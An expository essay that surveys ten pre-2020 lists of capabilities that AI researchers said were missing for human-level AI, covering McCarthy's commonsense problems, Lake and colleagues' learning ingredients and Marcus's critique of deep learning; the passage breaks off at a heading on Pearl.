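# What AI researchers before 2020 said was missing: where their lists agreed, where they differed, and how the items fared

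## What were the lists of missing capabilities, and who wrote them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. Many of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s wanted to build human-level AI, a machine that could do whatever people can do with their minds. Decades passed without one, and researchers occasionally wrote down what was still missing. A *gap list* is a published list of capabilities that its author believed AI lacked and needed for human-level intelligence, or for some stated large step towards it.

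### What "human-level" meant

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *What's Left to Do in Artificial Intelligence* (1988) that researchers wanted "to make computer programs as intelligent as people". He added that nobody should expect a program to do what people cannot, such as decide arbitrary formulas of predicate logic. He credited the goal to Alan Turing, who thought researchers could essentially reach it by 2000. McCarthy (2004) said that all the early workers in AI had aimed for human-level intelligence, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims began only in the 1970s.

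Later authors meant roughly this, but their standards differed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), wrote of "artificial general intelligence" and a human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues had a narrower target, stated in their title, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They said their article had little bearing on AI research that takes no inspiration from human cognition. For Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the mark of human intelligence was the ability to answer "What if I act?" and "What if I had acted differently?" These authors shared no common test, so a capability could be missing by one author's standard and present by another's.

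### Four schools

The authors fall into four schools: logic-based AI researchers, cognitive scientists, critics of deep learning, and researchers on reinforcement learning and rational agents.

Logic-based AI is the oldest. Its practitioners write down commonsense knowledge as statements in a logical language and have the machine reason by logical inference (Davis, 2017, *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*). Commonsense knowledge is what ordinary adults know about objects, people and everyday events and leave unsaid. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) works through an example in which McCarthy sits at his desk and wants to get to the airport. The program starts from 17 premises, including that he is at the desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk at home and drive within the county. From these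 it should deduce that he must walk to the car and then drive. In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the ideas half-baked. He pointed out that the deduction treats "at" as transitive, which would put everything next to everything if "at" means "right next to". A reader can inspect each step of such a program's reasoning, but someone has to get every premise right.

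Deep learning, by contrast, learns from examples. A neural network is made of simple units that multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add up the results and convert the sum to a number in a fixed range, often between zero and one, before passing it on. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. "Deep" means that the network has many layers. Marcus's main example was the network that brought Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attention in 2012, which had 60 million weights and learned from about a million images in a thousand categories. He defined deep learning, as people mostly used it then, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also deep networks,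 but they came into wide use after he wrote.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the *agent*) tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. One version estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that learns such values directly is *model-free*. A *model-based* agent first learns how its surroundings respond to actions and then plans with that knowledge. By 2015 researchers had combined deep networks with model-free learning, and the resulting programs learned to play simple video games from only the pixels and the score. The more general theory behind this work is the study of rational agents, which covers how any agent should choose actions to achieve its objectives.

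Several cognitive scientists, who study how minds work, proposed measuring machines against children. Lake and colleagues reasoned that whatever a small child can already do, whether innate or learned, is available before the child meets harder tasks, and later learning probably builds on it. Infants cannot report what they know, so psychologists show them an event that breaks a rule, such as an object that starts to move although nothing has touched it, and measure their surprise. David Gunning of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, suggested in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) that programs be shown the same videos to see whether they register surprise where infants do.

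### An early list, from 1959

McCarthy's airport paper also has one of the first gap lists in it. A system that is to evolve intelligence "of human order", he wrote, should have at least five features:

1. It can represent every possible behaviour, for instance by writing programs in a general-purpose language.
2. It can express interesting changes in behaviour simply.
3. It can improve all but the most routine aspects of its behaviour, including the mechanism that does the improving.
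4. It has, or evolves, concepts of partial success, because on hard problems clear successes and failures come too rarely to learn from.
5. It can create subroutines and use them as units in larger procedures, and has some notion of which subroutines are worth keeping.

McCarthy arrived at these five features by asking why existing programs learned so little. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weight it gave to various features of a position, but no existing or proposed program could have discovered a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers. McCarthy had two objections to having a machine learn by trying out arbitrary behaviours, although it could in theory learn any behaviour this way. Interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and a change that is small when described at a high level of abstraction may have no simple counterpart in a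 wiring diagram or a machine program. He therefore put most of his effort into the second feature, reasoning that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. A researcher could accept all five features and still reject this argument for using logic.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder, divided the field's research into five areas. One of the three items on McCarthy's 1988 list was the ability to break a problem into parts, think about each, and then think about how they interact. McCarthy thought programs played the board game Go badly because they lacked this ability. Thirty years later Marcus gave Go as an example of the stable, rule-bound world in which deep learning does well. Programs can evidently get better at a task without anyone having shown that they gained the ability whose absence was supposed to explain their failure.

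### Why researchers wrote them

Some authors wanted to set an agenda. Lake and colleagues said they were proposing core ingredients for more human-like machines. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 paper that was published in a journal in 2007, McCarthy also complained that slow progress and the pressure to exploit existing results had led many colleagues to redefine AI in a way that left the hard parts of the task to people.

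Others were criticising a dominant method. Marcus wanted to "temper some irrational exuberance" about deep learning. He feared that funding and interest would collapse as they had in the 1970s, but he was more worried that the field would get stuck on a class of models that was easy to work with but limited. Pearl's list also promoted his own work. It consists of seven tasks that he held to be beyond the machine learning of the time and that his own tools for causal modelling had already accomplished.

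Gunning's paper also had a link to research funding. He organized it around the Heilmeier Catechism, the standard questions DARPA uses to judge proposals, and singled out young researchers as rising stars in the agency's community. He stated, however, that the paper was "not a solicitation", or call for funding bids.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to correct expectations about AI. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), he guessed that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, and noted that 99 years had passed between Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves and their detection. He also scored four approaches to AI against a human child, giving the child six hundred points and each approach eight or nine. He admitted that some of the scoring was subjective, and the scores are best read as his opinion. He also said that his prescriptions might soon prove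 wrong.

### The ten lists

To be one of the ten, a list had to be made public by its author before 2020, name separate capabilities or problems rather than make a general complaint, and tie them to human-level AI or to a stated large step towards it. The selection from the qualifying lists favours well-known authors and includes at least two lists from each school.

Four more lists join the six already mentioned. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015) reviewed research on commonsense reasoning. Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2017), mostly at the AI company DeepMind, wrote *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) ended the second edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* with open issues. Stuart Russell (2019), co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, put his list in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers.

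| Author | Year | School | Entries | Stated purpose | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | 1996 (in print 2007) | Logic-based AI | 7 | Describe the problems between current AI and human level | An adult, or a robot in an adult's place, in everyday situations |
| Davis and Marcus | 2015 | Logic-based AI | 5 obstacles | Explain why progress on common sense was slow | An adult's everyday inferences |
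| Lake and colleagues | 2016 | Cognitive science | 7 | Propose ingredients for human-like learning machines | People, with infants and children as the guide |
| Gunning (DARPA) | 2018 | Cognitive science | 2 services, covering 4 areas | Outline strategies for machine common sense | Children of 0 to 18 months; an average adult |
| Marcus | 2018 | Critics of deep learning | 10 | Temper enthusiasm and ask what else AI needs | Human flexibility; reliability in use |
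| Pearl | 2018 | Critics of deep learning | 7 | Show what causal models make possible | A scientific reasoner who can answer "what if?" and "why?" |
| Brooks | 2018 | Critics of deep learning | 7 hard problems, 4 nearer goals | Say what remains unknown and how long it may take | A human child |
| Hassabis and colleagues | 2017 | Reinforcement learning and rational agents | 4 | Argue that neuroscience can guide AI | Humans and other animals |
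| Sutton and Barto | 2018 | Reinforcement learning and rational agents | 6 | Name open research issues | A learning agent fit for use in the real world |
| Russell | 2019 | Reinforcement learning and rational agents | 4 | Name the breakthroughs still to come | A general-purpose agent at human level or above |

The entry counts and the division into schools both involve judgement. McCarthy called heuristics, the rules of thumb that keep a search short, the area of "the largest qualitative gap" between people and computers. His count of seven excludes them because it comes from his closing summary, which doesn't mention them. Hassabis and colleagues drew on neuroscience and could be grouped with the cognitive scientists, but they are in the fourth group because DeepMind became known for reinforcement learning.

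The ten lists are also not independent, so agreement among them should count for somewhat less than a simple tally suggests. Marcus wrote one list and co-wrote another, in a different school. He thanked Davis for comments on his 2018 paper, which cites Lake and Pearl. Gunning took his map of the field from Davis and Marcus, and presented the work of Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors, as a model to follow. DARPA paid for part of Pearl's research.

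The ten lists are a skewed sample. Nearly all the authors were senior and famous, worked in the United States or Britain, and wrote in English. Researchers in China, Japan or continental Europe, and younger researchers anywhere, may have seen other gaps. Nine of the lists date from 2015 to 2019, when everyone had to take a position on deep learning. Perhaps most important, the lists over-represent people who thought something specific was missing, because a researcher who expected existing methods to reach human level with more data and computing power had little reason to write one.

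### Faults of a method and requirements on intelligence

All ten of Marcus's headings name faults of deep learning: it is data hungry, not sufficiently transparent, difficult to engineer with, and so on. McCarthy listed requirements for any intelligence and named no technique. He thought that his problems "will apply to any approach to human-level AI". The abstract of a lecture on the same theme, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (1998), likewise describes the remaining tasks as "independent of the AI methodology chosen".

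Engineers can remove a fault by extending the method or replacing it. Marcus allowed for this by putting "thus far" in nine of his ten headings. A fault is also not necessarily a gap in intelligence. Marcus said it was unclear how much the opacity of neural networks would matter in the long run, and people, who are the standard here, cannot read the workings of one another's brains either. Some faults do translate into requirements. If deep learning needs too many examples, a human-level system should be able to learn from a few, as a person can learn a new word from one definition. "Difficult to engineer with" is hard to turn into a requirement because it describes a burden on programmers.

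McCarthy's claim to generality also deserves some suspicion. He introduced one of his entries, the formal treatment of context, as an extension of mathematical logic, and a researcher who doesn't use logic might never need it in that form. He also doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for each entry.

Lake and colleagues stated requirements only for human-like intelligence, and they left open whether engineers should build the required ingredients in or let networks learn them. Pearl argued that a system that learns only from passive observation cannot work out the effects of actions, however much data it has, and concluded that human-level AI needs a model of reality. His argument applies only to machines that learn solely by passive observation, and he noted that children learn what actions do by playing with things.

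## What did logic-based AI and cognitive science say was missing?

The four lists from logic-based AI and cognitive science consist mostly of requirements. The logicians asked what knowledge a machine needs and in what form, while the cognitive scientists asked how people learn so much so quickly. The two groups use such different terms that the overlap between their lists shows mainly in their examples.

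### McCarthy's barometer

McCarthy gathered all his entries under one problem, the *common sense informatic situation*. "Informatic" refers to the information a reasoner has. In this situation, the known facts are incomplete, and nobody has settled in advance which facts matter. In a *bounded* informatic situation, by contrast, a person chooses the relevant phenomena before the reasoning starts. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path from Newton's law of gravitation chooses to ignore the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, someone has to write a new theory.

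His example is a physics exam question: find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants the student to read the barometer at the bottom and at the top, and to work out the height from the difference. Mercury is roughly 11,000 times as dense as air, so a difference of one millimetre means about 11 metres of building. But a student could also

- drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall (the height is ½gt², so three seconds means about 44 metres);
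- compare the barometer's height and shadow with the building's shadow;
- climb down the wall on a rope, using the barometer as a measuring rod;
- lower the barometer on a string and measure the string;
- offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the answer;
- ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

A machine grading these answers would need to know that janitors often know things about their buildings, that storeys are all about the same height, and that string stays the same length when laid on the ground. Even applying the formula for falling bodies requires everyday knowledge of buildings and roofs. Nobody could write down all the relevant facts beforehand, because the next student may think of another method.

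People usually cope by narrowing the problem. A student who knows that the question comes from a physics course infers that the barometer is there to measure air pressure. McCarthy wanted programs to narrow problems themselves, though he expected relevance to be difficult to formalize. In existing programs, the designer had already done the narrowing. McCarthy noted in *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000) that Mycin, a medical program, represented diseases, symptoms and drugs, but not doctors or events in time. In a talk on expert systems, he called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually can't detect their own limits.

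### The seven entries

The first missing item is *commonsense knowledge*. McCarthy thought researchers had not yet worked out what this knowledge consists of or how to represent it, especially for the effects of actions and other events. In one of his examples, a cup of hot coffee spills. A person can see, without measuring anything, that the coffee will probably burn Mr. A and that Mr. B is far enough away to be safe.

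The second entry is *epistemologically adequate languages*, languages that can express what a person or robot can actually find out. Physicists can describe wind with the density, temperature and velocity of the air and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A person standing in the wind doesn't have that information, but knows roughly how strong and gusty it is and where it comes from. A robot's language must be able to express this even without numbers.

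*Elaboration tolerance* is the ability to take in a new fact about a problem without starting again. McCarthy's test case was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A programmer can describe each state with three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, and have the machine search for a solution. Suppose someone adds that there is one oar on each bank, and that one person can cross with one oar but two people need both. The three numbers have no place for oars, so the programmer has to redesign the program, whereas a person can simply take the new fact into account. McCarthy collected about 25 such variations.

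*Nonmonotonic reasoning* is reasoning in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Standard logic never allows this: whatever follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more. Everyday reasoning allows it constantly. People assume that a bird can fly until they hear that it is a penguin. McCarthy (2004) used birds to show how his own method, *circumscription*, handles such cases. The programmer writes that things normally don't fly, that birds are abnormal in this respect, that birds normally do fly, and that penguins are abnormal in that respect. The program then assumes no more abnormality than these statements require, and concludes that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. In symbols, if E is the list of statements, P the predicate "abnormal" and Z the predicate "flies", circumscription asserts

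E(P, Z) ∧ ∀P′, Z′ [E(P′, Z′) → ¬(P′ < P)]

where P′ < P means that P′ holds of some, but not all, of the things that P holds of and of nothing else. The second half rules out every way of making the statements true with fewer exceptions. If someone adds that ostriches are abnormal birds too, the program no longer concludes that ostriches fly.

McCarthy used *contexts as objects* to mean that a program should be able to refer to a context and reason about it from outside. For example, "Holmes" names a judge in the context of American legal history and a poet in the context of American literary history. A program that can name both contexts can state that the poet was the judge's father without confusing the two men. McCarthy also wanted a program to be able to step outside the widest context it had used so far. In 2004 he admitted that the approach "hasn't been popular".

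*Introspection* is a system's ability to examine its own internal states. A reasoner needs this ability to judge whether it is using its thinking time well, or to notice that it lacks the information to solve a problem and must look elsewhere.

The last entry, *action*, covers three problems in writing down what events do. The frame problem is how to avoid stating everything that an event leaves unchanged, such as the colour of a chair that someone moves. The qualification problem is how to avoid listing every precondition, such as the usually unstated requirement that an airline passenger wear clothes. The ramification problem concerns side effects, such as a vase moving when someone moves the table under it. By 2004 McCarthy considered all three "significantly solved" in the situation calculus, a notation in which result(e, s) stands for the situation that follows when event e happens in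 situation s. The notation had improved, but someone still had to supply the facts. McCarthy also remained dissatisfied with the treatment of simultaneous and continuous events.

### Approximate concepts, heuristics and other approaches

The body of McCarthy's paper contains two more gaps. One is the handling of *approximate concepts*, which have no exact definition. For many rocks, there is no fact about whether they belong to Mount Everest. It is nevertheless true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed the mountain in 1953. Similarly, nobody can say exactly what a chicken's welfare over ten years consists of, yet wringing its neck plainly reduces it:

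Welfare(x, Result(Kill(x), s)) < Welfare(x, s)

The formula can be true even if neither side has a definite value. McCarthy thought it a waste of time to define such concepts precisely, and wanted machines to reason soundly with them as they are.

The other gap was in heuristics, or rules of thumb. He thought the enormous speed of computers disguised how bad programs were at this. He believed the underlying problem was that nobody could give a program advice suited to a particular subject or problem. In 1959 he had proposed expressing such advice as sentences, but almost forty years later neither he nor anyone else had started. His measure of success was a general reasoning program that, with good advice, ran at some fixed fraction of the speed of a special-purpose program, such as one-twentieth.

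McCarthy conceded that people don't seem to use logic as their basic internal language, but he held that the problems he identified face any approach. He said that approximate concepts, nonmonotonic reasoning and elaboration tolerance do not depend on the formalism. In 2004 he said that a longer list of requirements applied to both logic-based agents and neural networks. The barometer example supports this well, because its open-endedness comes from the building and the janitor, which any kind of machine has to deal with. A neural network also has to cope with the extra oars and the penguin. The argument is weaker for adequate languages, because that requirement assumes that a system keeps its knowledge in something like sentences.

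### Which kinds of common sense were tractable?

Davis and Marcus (2015) reviewed more than fifty years of research on commonsense reasoning and judged that researchers had a good theory of four kinds of it.

Reasoning about categories is the simplest kind. Lassie is a dog, dogs are mammals and mammals are furry, so Lassie is furry. Reasoning about time was largely solved too. If Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age, then he died first. The year of a death is roughly the year of birth plus the age at death, and both numbers are smaller for Mozart. Most reasoning about time can be reduced to a few linear inequalities like this. The third kind, reasoning about actions, was well understood if events happen one at a time, their outcomes are certain, there is a single actor and the reasoner knows everything relevant. Researchers also knew a good deal about how to relax these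 conditions. The fourth kind, *qualitative reasoning*, deals with the direction of change. For example, if the price of something rises, people will usually buy less of it.

These successes are mostly in what McCarthy called bounded situations. In 2000 he complained that most work on qualitative reasoning relied on the user to say which processes to take into account. He thought a system that has to be told this would often fail to reason at a human level.

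Davis and Marcus illustrated a problem beyond the state of the art with a scene from *The Godfather* in which Jack Woltz finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers see at once that Tom Hagen is warning him that if he doesn't cooperate, the same could happen to him. This understanding involves three mental states (Hagen foresaw that Woltz would realize something), a purpose and two hypotheticals, with complicated temporal and causal relations among them. Logicians had good theories of what card players know about one another's knowledge, because they could assume that every player thinks the game through completely, but they had no way to represent what Hagen and Woltz were thinking.

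Hidden complexity of this kind was one of five obstacles. Another was that researchers had barely studied many areas of everyday knowledge, such as biology and social institutions. A third was plausible reasoning, which includes McCarthy's nonmonotonic reasoning and reaches sensible conclusions that may turn out to be wrong. The fourth was the "long tail" of rare cases. A robot waiter shouldn't serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but texts hardly ever mention this, and the robot may never face the situation. The last obstacle was choosing the right level of generality. Sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not the pin. A rule about pins and carrots is too narrow to be useful, but a rule about sharp objects in general has to account for a pin in water, where the hole closes immediately.

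The large projects had not overcome these obstacles. Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, began in 1984 as a ten-year project. Its public version of 2012 had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of them about categories, and nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. NELL, a program that collects facts from the Web, had found 9,047 instances of "amphibian" by June 2015 and none of "poem". Gunning blamed Cyc's troubles mainly on its black-or-white symbols, which never quite match the concepts people use. McCarthy's approximate concepts pose the same difficulty, although he thought logic could be extended to handle it. Davis and Marcus also complained that the field had essentially no benchmarks for common sense, so they based their own verdict on telling examples and the state of the projects rather than on measured scores.

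### Handwritten characters and Frostbite

Lake and colleagues did have numbers. They posed two challenges, both about learning, and used them to argue for each of their ingredients.

The Characters Challenge is to build a machine that learns as much from a single example of an unfamiliar letter as a person does. A person who has seen one example can recognize other people's versions of the letter, write it, divide it into strokes, and invent new letters in the style of the same alphabet. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best neural networks made errors on 0.2% of the test images, which is close to human performance, but the collection included 6,000 training images of each digit.

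Lake and two co-workers had already built a program, Bayesian Program Learning, that went part of the way. It treats each character as a small drawing program that picks simple pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes, and joins the strokes into a character. Given one image, the system looks for a drawing program that would probably have produced it, and can then run that program again to make new examples. After training on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it matched people at recognizing a new character from one example. People made errors about 4% of the time. The best neural networks made errors 23% of the time when trained on the same five alphabets, and still made two to three times as many errors as people when trained on thirty. This shows that a system with the right ingredients can match people on letters, but not that other kinds of system can't. Lake and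 colleagues also acknowledged that they had built in some important knowledge of structure that people may well learn.

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player jumps between moving ice floes, and each jump onto a white floe adds a piece to an igloo. The player has to finish the igloo and get inside before time runs out, while avoiding birds, bears and the water. The deep Q-network (DQN), a program from 2015, learns the values Q(s, a) with a deep network. It had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead. Lake and colleagues compared DQN and two improved versions with a professional gamer.

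| Player | Experience of the game | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | About 1.5% |
| Professional gamer | About 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | Below 10% |
| DQN with better replay of past experience | 2 hours | Below 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | About 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | About 46% |
| The same | Full training | 83% |
| DQN with better replay and parameter sharing | Full training | 96% |

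The improved programs had nearly caught up on score by 2016, so the challenge was about how quickly a player learns and how flexibly it can use what it has learned. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, watched two minutes of expert play and then played the game themselves. Ullman scored 7,810 points after 15 minutes and Tenenbaum 6,710 after at most 20, against the professional's average of 4,335. The trial was informal, both players knew what they hoped to show, and their single sessions were compared with an average across thirty. Even so, the difference between minutes and hundreds of hours is too large for these flaws to explain.

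Lake and colleagues proposed testing flexibility by changing the goal. A person who can play Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a little, or touch every ice floe exactly once. They expected a trained DQN to need retraining for such variants, and even for the original game if someone changed the colours, but they gave no measurements. A reviewer objected that people and the DQN are not doing the same task, because people bring years of experience to the game and the DQN has none. In reply, Lake and colleagues agreed that people never start from scratch and said that machines should learn to use prior knowledge as well.

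### The ingredients

Two of their seven ingredients are things that infants already have, which they called "start-up software".

*Intuitive physics* is an everyday grasp of how objects behave. Two-month-old infants expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths, and not to pass through each other. By about six months, they expect a liquid, but not a solid, to go through certain barriers. Lake and colleagues favoured the theory that people run a rough mental simulation, like the physics software in a video game. Such a simulation can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall, and also what would happen if two of the blocks were glued together or if the blocks were made of ice. A neural network called PhysNet had learned to judge whether towers would fall, and did as well as people on photographs of real blocks. But it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes, and learned only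 to judge whether towers of two to four cubes would fall.

*Intuitive psychology* is the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. If one figure blocks another's way to a box, infants and adults tend to see this as hindering. If the box contains something dangerous that the other figure doesn't know about, blocking becomes helping. A learner that reasons about what each figure wants and believes can work out such cases, while one that relied on visual cues would need a new exception for each. In Frostbite, someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that they are dangerous without first dying in the game.

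The next three ingredients concern learning. *Compositionality* means building new ideas from known parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can understand it as wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. *Causality* means having a model that resembles the process that produced the data. A network can generate convincing images of digits without anything like pen strokes, but Bayesian Program Learning generates them stroke by stroke. Lake and colleagues considered this important to its success with single examples. *Learning-to-learn* means that earlier tasks make later ones easier. After practising 13 Atari games for 18.5 hours each, one system could reach scores on new games in one or two million frames that might otherwise have taken four or five million. Lake and colleagues found anecdotally that people reached the same scores in a few minutes.

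The last two ingredients are about speed, because rich models are slow to use. One is *approximate inference*, in which a network trained on the answers to earlier problems can propose a likely answer to a new one without a long search. The other combines *model-based and model-free* learning. People seem to plan when a task is new and rely on habit once it is familiar, and simulated plans can train those habits.

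Language is missing from this list, although Lake and colleagues said that a full human-like machine "must have language at its core". They left it out because children have intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and rapid learning before they master language, and use these abilities to acquire it. They hoped that understanding the earlier abilities would help researchers explain language. They also said the list was not meant to be complete. The order in which children develop is better evidence about children than about machines, which could in principle learn from text first.

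### A child's knowledge and an adult's

In DARPA's concept paper, Gunning proposed a separate system for each of these two routes. One would learn from experience, like a child, and the other would learn from reading the Web, "like a research librarian".

The child-like system would model three of the six areas that psychologists had studied most closely in infants: objects, agents and places. It would leave out number, shapes and social relationships. Its tests would follow the milestones of the first 18 months, such as learning that agents have goals or that an unsupported object falls. At the first level the system would have to predict what will happen in a video, at the second learn the properties of a new object, agent or place, and at the third solve a problem. To pass, it would have to perform as well as children at each level.

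The librarian would store the facts an average adult knows and answer questions about them, posed in ordinary language or based on pictures. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had collected many such questions from the public and kept its test set hidden so that nobody could train on the answers.

Gunning thought the most serious limitation of earlier work was perhaps its lack of concepts grounded in perception and movement. For example, a person asked whether an elephant can fit through a doorway probably imagines the scene. This view supports the child-like system much more than the librarian, which might instead learn from text that elephants are too big. Because he proposed separate tests, a program could do well on the test of adult facts without having an infant's knowledge.

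### What the schools shared, and what logicians had no need to list

The oars in McCarthy's river puzzle and the altered goals in Frostbite test nearly the same ability. In each case, someone adds a sentence to a familiar problem, and the solver has to use existing knowledge instead of starting again. A state description with three numbers fails because it cannot represent the oars. If Lake and colleagues were right, a DQN would fail because it has learned which moves earn points but has no separate model of the game to plan with.

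Both schools also wanted machines to know how ordinary objects and people behave, and to work out what follows from an action. Both doubted that machines could gain these abilities by learning to classify. McCarthy called classification "a very limited kind of learning problem" in 2004, and Lake and colleagues distinguished recognizing patterns from building models. McCarthy's 2004 requirements were closer to the cognitive scientists' than his earlier seven. They included knowledge of other agents' goals and fears, and reasoning about what would have happened if another car had come over the hill. He also asked what babies are born with that programs lack, and suggested a grasp of lasting, flexible, three-dimensional objects.

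The schools differed most over learning. None of McCarthy's seven entries is about learning from a few examples, which was the main concern of Lake and colleagues. A logical program can acquire a fact from a single sentence if someone states it. McCarthy also held that a system can learn only what it can represent, which made representation the more urgent problem.

Compositional structure is absent from McCarthy's seven simply because his programs had it from the beginning. In a 1963 version of his airport paper, he expected the program to use a part of predicate calculus, a language that builds any number of sentences from a small stock of symbols according to fixed rules. Once a program has the relation On(x, y), it can apply it to any two blocks, including blocks that nobody had mentioned before. Adding a sentence also leaves the older sentences in place, so a logical program does not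 lose old knowledge in the way that a neural network can when it trains on something new. Lake and colleagues had to ask for compositional structure because they found only a limited form of it in neural networks. This omission therefore does not mean McCarthy thought machines could do without it, and a count of his entries understates how far he agreed with Lake and colleagues.

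## What did the critics of deep learning say was missing?

The three critics of deep learning each started from what it had recently achieved and identified different things it lacked.

### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus mixed capabilities that machines lacked with complaints about building and using neural networks.

| Limit of deep learning | Missing capability or engineering complaint? |
|---|---|
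| Data hungry | Capability: learning from a definition or a few examples |
| Shallow, with limited transfer | Capability: using old learning in altered situations |
| No natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Capability: building and understanding nested structures |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Capability: drawing conclusions that a text leaves unstated |
| Not sufficiently transparent | Engineering complaint |
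| Not well integrated with prior knowledge | Both: researchers left knowledge out, and networks had no easy way to take it in |
| Cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation | Capability: knowing what produces what |
| Presumes a largely stable world | Capability: coping with change |
| Answers cannot be fully trusted | Mostly an engineering complaint, and partly a result of the other limits |
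| Difficult to engineer with | Engineering complaint |

Marcus made up the word *schmister*, meaning a sister over 10 but under 21, to show how little data people need. Anyone who hears this definition can say at once whether a friend has a schmister. Deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition, and worked best with thousands of examples or more.

His best evidence concerned transfer. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bats a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular video claimed that DeepMind's program "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best technique. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor to that program. The successor failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen, so it had probably not learned what a wall is. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 language models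 that answered questions by finding the right words in a passage. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In both experiments the programs did well on the original task and badly on a slightly altered one, which is good evidence that they had learned something superficial, though not that every network must.

Hierarchical structure is the nesting of parts within larger parts. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", "set a record" describes the teenager, although "the Atlantic" is closer. Most language models of the time treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found in 2017 that such networks did well when the test resembled the training data, but failed badly when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically.

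Marcus relied mostly on examples when discussing open-ended inference, prior knowledge and causation. A reader who can't tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" can't infer who is leaving whom. No training set covers how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it can't as easily learn that growing up causes both. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on commonsense questions, though he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried it on them. His judgement therefore rested on his view of how networks work rather than on any failed attempt.

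To support his complaint that deep learning assumes a stable world, he compared it to Google Flu Trends, which at first predicted flu well from Web searches but then missed the peak of the 2013 season. To support his complaint that deep learning can't be fully trusted, he cited vision systems that mistook yellow and black stripes for a school bus and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. His two remaining complaints concerned programmers' work. A programmer can name a variable "last_character_typed", but can identify a number inside a network only by its position. Engineers can build an aeroplane engine from parts with guaranteed performance, but a learned component has no comparable guarantee.

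Marcus argued that many of these problems arose because networks could fill in gaps between their training examples but could not go beyond them. He had demonstrated this in 1997 with small three-layer networks trained to copy their input, f(x) = x. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number. For 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the correct value for the last output unit was always 0 during training, and the network learned to leave that unit off. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

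The rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and put a 0 there" fit the training examples equally well. People favour the simpler rule. A network can't learn that preference from the examples, so the preference has to come from somewhere else.

### Ten components to build in

Marcus suggested where it might come from in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in the same month. He described cognition as a function of four things, f(a, r, k, e): innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. He then proposed ten innate components, most of them formats:

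- representations of objects;
- structured, algebraic representations, which combine parts as an equation does;
- operations over variables, which work for any value, as "copy x" does;
- a distinction between types and tokens, such as between dogs in general and one particular dog;
- formats for sets, places, routes, the courses of moving objects, obstacles, and individuals that persist over time;
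- a format for *affordances*, the uses that an object offers, such as sitting on it;
- spatiotemporal contiguity, or connectedness in space and time;
- causality;
- translational invariance, which means treating an object as the same when it appears elsewhere in an image;
- a capacity for weighing costs against benefits.

Marcus's list combined components he had argued for in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, with others from Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants. He soon noticed that he had left out time, which he called a "glaring omission", and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. Of the items on the list, operations over variables would solve the copying problem directly, and translational invariance was already built into deep learning's image-recognition networks. Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer who had introduced that design, held that none of the ten items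 had to be innate. Marcus admitted that he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems, so his list is best read as a set of hypotheses.

### Pearl's three levels

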